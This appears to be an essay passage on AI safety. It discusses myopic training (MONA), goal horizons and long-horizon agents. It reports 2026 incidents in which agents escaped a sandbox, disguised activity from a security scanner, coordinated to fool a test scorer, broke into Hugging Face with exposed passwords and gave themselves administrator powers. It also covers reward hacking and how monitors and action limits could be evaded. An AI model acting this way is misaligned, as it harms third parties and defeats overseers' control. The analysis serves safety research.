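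Ngo thinks manipulation could return as well. He imagines an agent that writes a bestselling novel one paragraph at a time and plans to include pro-AI propaganda. The overseer judges the first paragraph by predicting the rest of the book. The propaganda in that prediction influences the overseer, who gives the paragraph a slightly higher score. Training then reinforces the plan to manipulate the overseer. A vaguer prediction might leave out the propaganda, but Ngo doubts it would be detailed enough to train an agent for difficult work. To approve a rocket part, for instance, the overseer may need to know exactly how the part will fit into the finished rocket.

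Rohin Shah, later senior author on the MONA paper, replied that small mistakes matter less in approval than in reward. One well-known RL agent was meant to win a boat race but learned to drive in circles hitting targets, because that earned more points. A person judging each action wouldn't have approved of the circling. Similarly, an overseer could disapprove of an agent's first steps toward taking over the world, even if those steps would help it collect more berries.

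Ngo answered that an overseer who notices a takeover could penalise it under ordinary RL too. Shah thinks people are better at judging actions than at designing rewards, and that they often judge by habit or principle without calculating consequences. He also expects the overseer to be more capable than the agent, perhaps with help from other AI systems. Ngo doubts that this kind of judgement can train an agent to find new strategies. Neither claims that myopic training will reliably produce a system that thinks myopically.

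The MONA experiments offer some support for both Ngo's argument and Shah's view. In the loan task, hacking returned when approval depended on what happened next, as Ngo's argument would suggest. But in the programming task, a crude score for the tests was enough to train a useful agent, even though the score ignored how much of the problem the tests covered. That fits Shah's view that approval doesn't have to reproduce every consequence. However, these tasks were easy for people to judge, so they don't show whether approval would work for an agent expected to surpass its overseer.

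Ngo's equivalence also assumes that the agent can't interfere with its training. He accepts that an agent able to raise its future rewards would have a reason to do so under ordinary RL but much less reason under myopic training. He doubts that this matters, because an agent is unlikely to discover such tampering by chance and would probably have to intend it already. MONA's results suggest that he is wrong about simpler hacks, since the camera agent learned to block the camera through ordinary RL without anyone giving it that intention.

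### Myopic agents that still act for the future

Even an agent that cares only about its current reward might sometimes act as if it cared about later rewards. In *Open Problems with Myopia*, Mark Xu and Evan Hubinger describe a button that gives an agent 1 point in this episode and takes away 10 in the next. A myopic agent should press it. Refusing gives up reward now for more later, as a deceptively aligned system does in training.

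The agent may refuse to press the button because it expects its earlier self to have reasoned the same way. If it presses the button, its earlier self probably did too, which leaves it with 1 − 10 = −9 points. If it refuses, it probably has 0. The agent can't change the past, but refusing is still the right choice under some theories of rational choice. The Q-learning agent in Krueger and colleagues' tests cooperated with its past self by accident, but a more sophisticated agent could do so deliberately.

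Another possible reason is that the agent is unsure when it is acting. Suppose pressing the button takes 10 points from every agent after step 1,000. An agent that thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is already past that step expects to lose more than it gains. Similarly, an agent that can't tell whether it is in training or in use might behave deceptively in case doing so benefits it now.

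Xu and Hubinger also imagine an agent that suspects an earlier agent is simulating it to decide whether it should exist. The later agent might give up a point to help the earlier one, even though it can no longer benefit if it already exists. An agent could also have the goal of never pressing the button. That goal is myopic, but it doesn't lead the agent to take the immediate reward.

One suggestion is to design agents that don't reason in these ways, for example by making them always treat copies of themselves as strangers. But such an agent might do better by rewriting its own rules, which could give it a reason to abandon the restriction. Another is to separate the overseer's approval from the agent's influence, for instance by giving the overseer less persuasive information about an action. This reduces the risk of manipulation but makes it harder for the overseer to recognise a good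 plan.

These problems mostly concern agents that reason about their own situation, and ordinary training may discourage some of these problems. In the button example, pressing always earns one more point in the current episode, so simple myopic training should reinforce pressing. It is less clear whether a capable agent would keep following that pattern in a new situation.

In February 2026, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research considered a similar concern about systems that want only reward, which is whether someone outside the training process could influence them with promises. For example, a rival country might promise to reward copies of the AI later if the AI helps it now. Redwood thought it "worryingly likely" that such promises would work and considered the possible remedies somewhat unreliable.

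Redwood Research still thinks a short goal horizon reduces the danger. Its *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* compares systems that care only about the reward for their current actions with systems that secretly share a long-term goal. Systems of the first kind are less likely to work together and may take little to satisfy. But Redwood Research expects they would still pose an enormous risk if they became far more capable than people.

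### Can developers show that it works?

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from highly capable AI. It includes limited planning horizons as a possible safeguard, citing MONA, and acknowledges that they lower performance. It concludes that myopic training can reduce risk by removing the incentive for reward hacking that an overseer wouldn't notice, but that developers will find it hard to demonstrate the benefit.

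MONA's benefit is hard to demonstrate in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system's risks are acceptably low. Suppose a company trains one agent with ordinary RL and another with MONA and finds no hacking in either. MONA may have made no difference, or the first agent may be hacking without anyone noticing. MONA is most useful in the second situation, but the company can't see its effect there. Farquhar and colleagues could measure the effect only because they had built the hacks into their experiments.

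Shah and colleagues think showing that a training process doesn't encourage harmful instrumental goals could make developers significantly more confident in a system, though it might not be a complete safety case. Their plan relies mainly on better oversight during training, along with monitoring and access controls meant to prevent severe harm even if the training fails.

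## Are today's language-model agents long-horizon systems?

Language-model agents can do long tasks, and developers train the newest ones on tasks that take hours or days. It is much less clear whether the agents' own goals extend beyond the current task.

### From the next word to a week of work

An agent usually begins as a next-word predictor. Its training horizon is little more than a word, but its task horizon is much longer because it can imitate the long plans that people write.

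Developers then use reinforcement learning to train the model on rated replies. This reinforces every word of a reply that people liked, so the first word of a 400-word reply now gets credit for how the reply ended. The training horizon grows from roughly one word to 400, but it still ends at the rating.

RL on the results of long tasks, such as fixing a bug, extends the training horizon to the end of the task, which may be hours away. The task horizon also grows, because the agent learns to recover from mistakes and keep going. The goal horizon probably extends at least to the final test and could extend further.

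Rohin Shah, who leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, doubts that a model's horizon stretches very far by default. In a June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said developers might run RL over "a week or a month at most", not a year. In his notes to the episode, Wiblin gives the current limit as a week. Shah therefore expects a model to learn to take any opportunity to get a high score by the end of that period. He thinks training could plausibly produce a deceptive model with longer-term ambitions, and he works on preventing that, but he knows of no compelling argument that it would happen by default.

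Finally, developers give the model tools and a place to save notes, and call it again whenever it stops. This lengthens the task horizon without further training. Suppose a model trained on one-hour tasks writes a progress note at the end of each hour, and a program restarts it with that note. After 100 calls it has worked on one project for about four days, although training never reinforced an action for anything that happened more than an hour later. Notes can also lengthen the goal horizon. If the note includes an instruction to keep costs down until December, every new call starts with a goal that extends to December.

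### What a time horizon in hours measures

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the task horizon. It estimates how long skilled people need for each task in a set, runs an agent on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. The curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a person needs to do the task, b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the agent's *time horizon*, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If h is 8 hours and b is 1, the agent completes 80% of 2-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks.

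An agent with an 8-hour time horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that would take a person eight hours, though it may finish one in 20 minutes. Because it fails at the other half, an 8-hour horizon doesn't mean that someone can safely leave it alone for a day. The estimate also depends on which tasks are tested. Once an agent completes most of the longest ones, the data no longer show the task length at which its success rate would fall to half.

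A task benchmark measures an agent's capability. The tester supplies the goal, and the run ends when the task ends. An agent that gives no weight to anything after the final test could get the same score as one that also gives weight to whether it is still running next year.

### Persistence on a single task

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes problems with an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points. OpenAI's staff then tried it on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. They told it to post its results only on Slack, the messaging service the company uses, but the contest's instructions were to submit them on the public site GitHub.

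The model followed the contest's instructions. It was running in a *sandbox*, an environment meant to isolate it from outside systems, and spent an hour finding a way out so it could make the submission. Earlier models had given up at that point. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it.

The model's behavior in this episode did not require a goal beyond the submission. The model had two conflicting instructions and followed the wrong one. A less persistent model could have made the same mistake without causing harm.

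In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. A security scanner blocked it, so it disguised what it was doing. OpenAI concluded that each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something nobody would approve. It paused access to the model, wrote new tests based on these failures and added a monitor that follows the whole run and can stop it.

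OpenAI also found that its models retained instructions less well on long runs. Training the model to retain them kept its behaviour within bounds for longer. So at least some of the misbehaviour came from failing to retain the user's limits, which is a different problem from giving too much weight to the distant future.

### What the agents that attacked Hugging Face wanted

An incident in July 2026 gives much more evidence about what such agents pursue. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must use one specified weakness to break into a program and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. Agents that were supposed to be isolated found ways to communicate, reached the internet and used exposed passwords and software flaws to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from an internal research model, which OpenAI's *The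 Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes as comparable in scale to the company's public model GPT-5.6 Sol.

Three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. They report that about 1,200 agents used a shared message board between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

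Most of these agents had tasks that were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the test's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Within hours, the agents worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. But they believed that the test's scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way, so they spent the following days looking for a way to fool the scorer.

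The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI wasn't checking the transcripts, so the agents could have submitted the calculated flags and received full marks.

Wijk and colleagues used AI agents to classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour of recruitment. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
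|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The researchers didn't have time to check these classifications in detail, but the classifications suggest that the attack was a means of passing the test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, had a similar impression. He told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been somewhat cautious.

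The 66 agents that sought infrastructure or passwords were seeking power as a means to a goal only days away. As in the earlier calculation, control is useful to an agent that can gain and use it before its horizon ends. The agents took about 30 hours after obtaining their first working Hugging Face passwords to run their own code on the company's servers, and many had enough budget to run for several days. An agent limited to an hour would have had much less reason to try.

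OpenAI's own analysis also points to persistence, since its agents rarely gave up on a task and were more likely to join the message board the longer they were allowed to reason. Training had rewarded similar behaviour. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but found a way to reach the original and copied it. Another had to give a social media post a particular time stamp, which its interface didn't allow, so it gave itself administrator powers and changed the time. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. This is close to Shah's prediction of a model that takes whatever route leads to a high score by the end of the task.

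Some agents, however, worked toward results they would never see. They set up scripts to report on the scorer after their own runs had ended, which could help only other agents. Others volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chances. The agent that started the main message board handed its notes to a newcomer with more budget left, and the newcomer then organised hundreds of other agents. The shared project therefore had a longer horizon than some of the agents working on it.

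An agent that cared only about its own score wouldn't do this, so Shah's prediction doesn't cover everything that happened. But the behaviour doesn't have to come from a long-term goal. OpenAI trains its models to work with other agents through an official tool, and it found that this training had also reinforced improvised collaboration in rare cases. The agents may have treated messages from others as instructions. Many also believed they had spoiled their own chances by seeing the flag too early, so they had little to lose by helping. One agent agreed to end its run for the others, despite having a very large budget left, after reasoning that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero". The agent that first proposed the reporting scripts deleted its own script minutes before submitting, because it judged the risk to its task too great.

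Persistence on one task, plus a learned habit of helping other agents, explains most of this behaviour, but the evidence doesn't rule out longer-term goals. Wijk and colleagues didn't investigate how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. A large share of the agents also stopped suddenly on 12 July, probably because of an outside process, so nobody knows what they would have done after learning how to fool the scorer.

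### Do agents become less coherent over long runs?

An agent's goal can change during a long run, which researchers call *goal drift*. The agents on the message board began with separate tasks, moved on to shared projects for fooling the scorer, and then attacked Hugging Face. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and at least one refused because it considered it malicious. OpenAI attributes the change partly to messages from other agents.

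If a few messages can redirect an agent within hours, it seems unlikely to hold on to a secret plan for years. But the same weakness makes it hard to keep the agent within the limits its user set.

Anthropic's *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) examines whether AI systems fail by consistently pursuing the wrong thing or by behaving erratically. It relies on a standard way of splitting up error:

average squared error = bias² + variance

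Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers scatter around their own average. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that answers 14 on every attempt has a squared error of 16, all from bias. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half also has a squared error of 16, but all of it comes from variance. The second model is incoherent in the sense that its errors have no consistent direction. The researchers found that the longer models spent reasoning and acting, the larger the share of their error that came from variance.

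This is somewhat reassuring about long-horizon agents, since a takeover would need many steps that all serve the same goal, but it is less reassuring when there are many agents. If each of 1,000 agents has an independent 0.1% chance of finding a way past some safeguard, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. In the Hugging Face attack, one agent found the passwords and posted them. It later found a way to extract private data, and another agent reproduced the method and posted it. Hundreds of others then joined. Erratic agents can still make steady progress if they copy each other's successes and ignore the failures.

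### Could people with short-term tools hold their own?

Barak and Edelman think short-horizon systems could do most of the valuable work, in which case companies wouldn't need long-horizon agents. They also argue that anyone worried about losing control to AI should compare a long-term AI with people who have short-term AI tools, since people wouldn't face it unaided. They imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI.

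In the first firm, an AI adviser might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share. The chief executive can follow the reasoning and later check whether market share grew. In the second firm, the AI follows a strategy that nobody can summarise and that pays off only if the firm sticks with it to the end. Barak and Edelman see little or no evidence that such strategies would be much better, because real economies and societies are chaotic.

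In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. Suppose the error in a firm's estimate of its market's current state doubles every month, and forecasts become useless once the error is as large as the thing being forecast. With an initial error of one part in a thousand, the firm can forecast about 10 months ahead. An AI whose initial error is 1,000 times smaller can forecast about 20 months ahead, only 10 months further.

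They also cite cognitive test scores of Swedish men. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, while chief executives of large companies scored about 0.85 above and mayors about 0.6. If long-term leadership depended mainly on intelligence, one might expect the leaders to score higher than the doctors. But in the same data, chief executives of larger companies scored higher on average, which suggests that ability does matter in these jobs. Differences among people are also weak evidence about a system far outside the human range.

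The chaos argument is better, but it applies to plans that depend on predicting events years ahead. An agent can revise its plan as events unfold, and resources are especially useful to an agent that can't predict what it will need. The attack on Hugging Face took days. Barak and Edelman also expect AI to surpass people at hacking, and a long-term AI could use short-term hacking tools as easily as its opponents.

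The incident also gives some evidence of how well people can defend themselves with short-term tools. A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, but staff decided they didn't need to stop the test. On 5 July they found that agents had taken over part of the company's software, and they resumed testing two days later, after making repairs. OpenAI didn't connect its agents with the attack until 20 July, but Hugging Face had locked the agents out by 13 July.

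For the test, OpenAI had switched off its ordinary safeguards, including an AI reviewer that checks an agent's riskier actions before they take effect. In preliminary experiments on records of the attack, the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. This supports Barak and Edelman's view that short-term systems can help contain long-term ones, although OpenAI was testing its own product on an attack that had already happened.

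### Safety research and the pressure for autonomy

Much safety research seems suited to short-term systems, since Barak and Edelman count scientific papers among the work that people can judge on its merits. They suggest using AI tools to produce far more software that is mathematically proven to be secure. A computer can check such a proof line by line, however it was found, and the system that found it needs no goal beyond the proof.

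Investigations are harder to check. Wijk and colleagues had more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, which was too much for them to read. They chose the questions and had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis. They say the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without the model. But it overlooked a large amount of data for one chart, invented differences between two datasets, and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was studying. It produced well over a thousand pages, and the researchers had to accept much of its work without checking it.

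So safety research may not need AI with long-term goals, but it does need people who can evaluate the results. If those people can't keep up, they'll be tempted to let the system decide what to investigate next, and its task horizon will grow.

Businesses face the same temptation. If an agent takes 500 steps to finish a job and a person needs two minutes to check each one, the checking takes almost 17 hours. A company that skips the checks saves most of that time immediately, while the risk may fall on someone else, as it did on Hugging Face. OpenAI calls persistent models crucial for complex tasks. After the failures of its long-running model, it tested new safeguards and then restored limited internal access. A method such as MONA, which gives up some good plans to avoid harmful ones, has to compete with these incentives.

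### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote the proposal to ban advanced long-term planners, wants to build a capable system that isn't an agent. His "Scientist AI" would explain and predict the world honestly without trying to change it. For example, a drug company could ask it how likely a compound is to damage the liver, and the system would have no goal that depended on whether the company went ahead.

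In an interview with Wiblin recorded in April 2026, Bengio said he now believes developers can turn the same honest predictor into a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. However, the questions put to the predictor can introduce a goal. Suppose a program repeatedly queries the predictor for the step most likely to make a company as rich as possible in ten years, and then takes that step. The predictor still has no goal of its own, but together with the program it forms a long-horizon agent. The program could also query the predictor about whether each step would cause serious harm, and reject any step predicted to do so. The agent's safety would then depend on the accuracy of those predictions, including for plans no one has tried before.

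Critics doubt that the design would be as sound in practice as in theory. They also think it might come too late, because the leading companies' systems are improving quickly and are expensive to match.

### Limiting how long an agent acts alone

Takayuki Osogami of IBM Research proposes in *AI Agents Should be Regulated* that regulators limit how many actions an agent may take in a row without human involvement. He thinks single actions are harmless under normal conditions because developers can identify and exclude the harmful ones, and that short combinations are probably safe too. But he thinks nobody can be sure of the safety of a sequence of thousands or millions of actions that an agent has optimised for some goal.

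In its simplest form, Osogami's rule allows an agent to take T actions in a row if experience shows that sequences of up to T − 1 actions carry very low risk. Regulators could begin with a small T and raise it as evidence accumulates. An agent can count its own actions, so the rule doesn't require anyone to measure the state of the whole environment, which he considers impractical in the open world.

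OpenAI's experience supports his focus on sequences, since its long-running model reached an unacceptable result through steps that looked acceptable. It gives less support to the idea that single actions are harmless. In one test of OpenAI's new safeguards, the model issued a single command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop, but the command happened to time out.

Raising the limit one step at a time also has a weakness. If gaining control of something takes 1,001 actions, an agent limited to 1,000 might never try, and people would treat its clean record as evidence for raising the limit to 1,001. The rule works best if dangerous sequences have shorter, less harmful versions that people would notice first.

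Agents can also divide a long sequence of actions among themselves. Osogami rejects a limit based on computing power partly because agents may coordinate and reuse results stored by other agents. A limit on actions has the same problem. On the message board, agents near the end of their budgets left files and instructions for others to continue from. If each agent could take only 1,000 actions, a chain of 50 agents could still take 50,000 in pursuit of one goal. Regulators would have to count the whole chain's actions, but OpenAI didn't initially recognise the significance of the messages connecting its agents.
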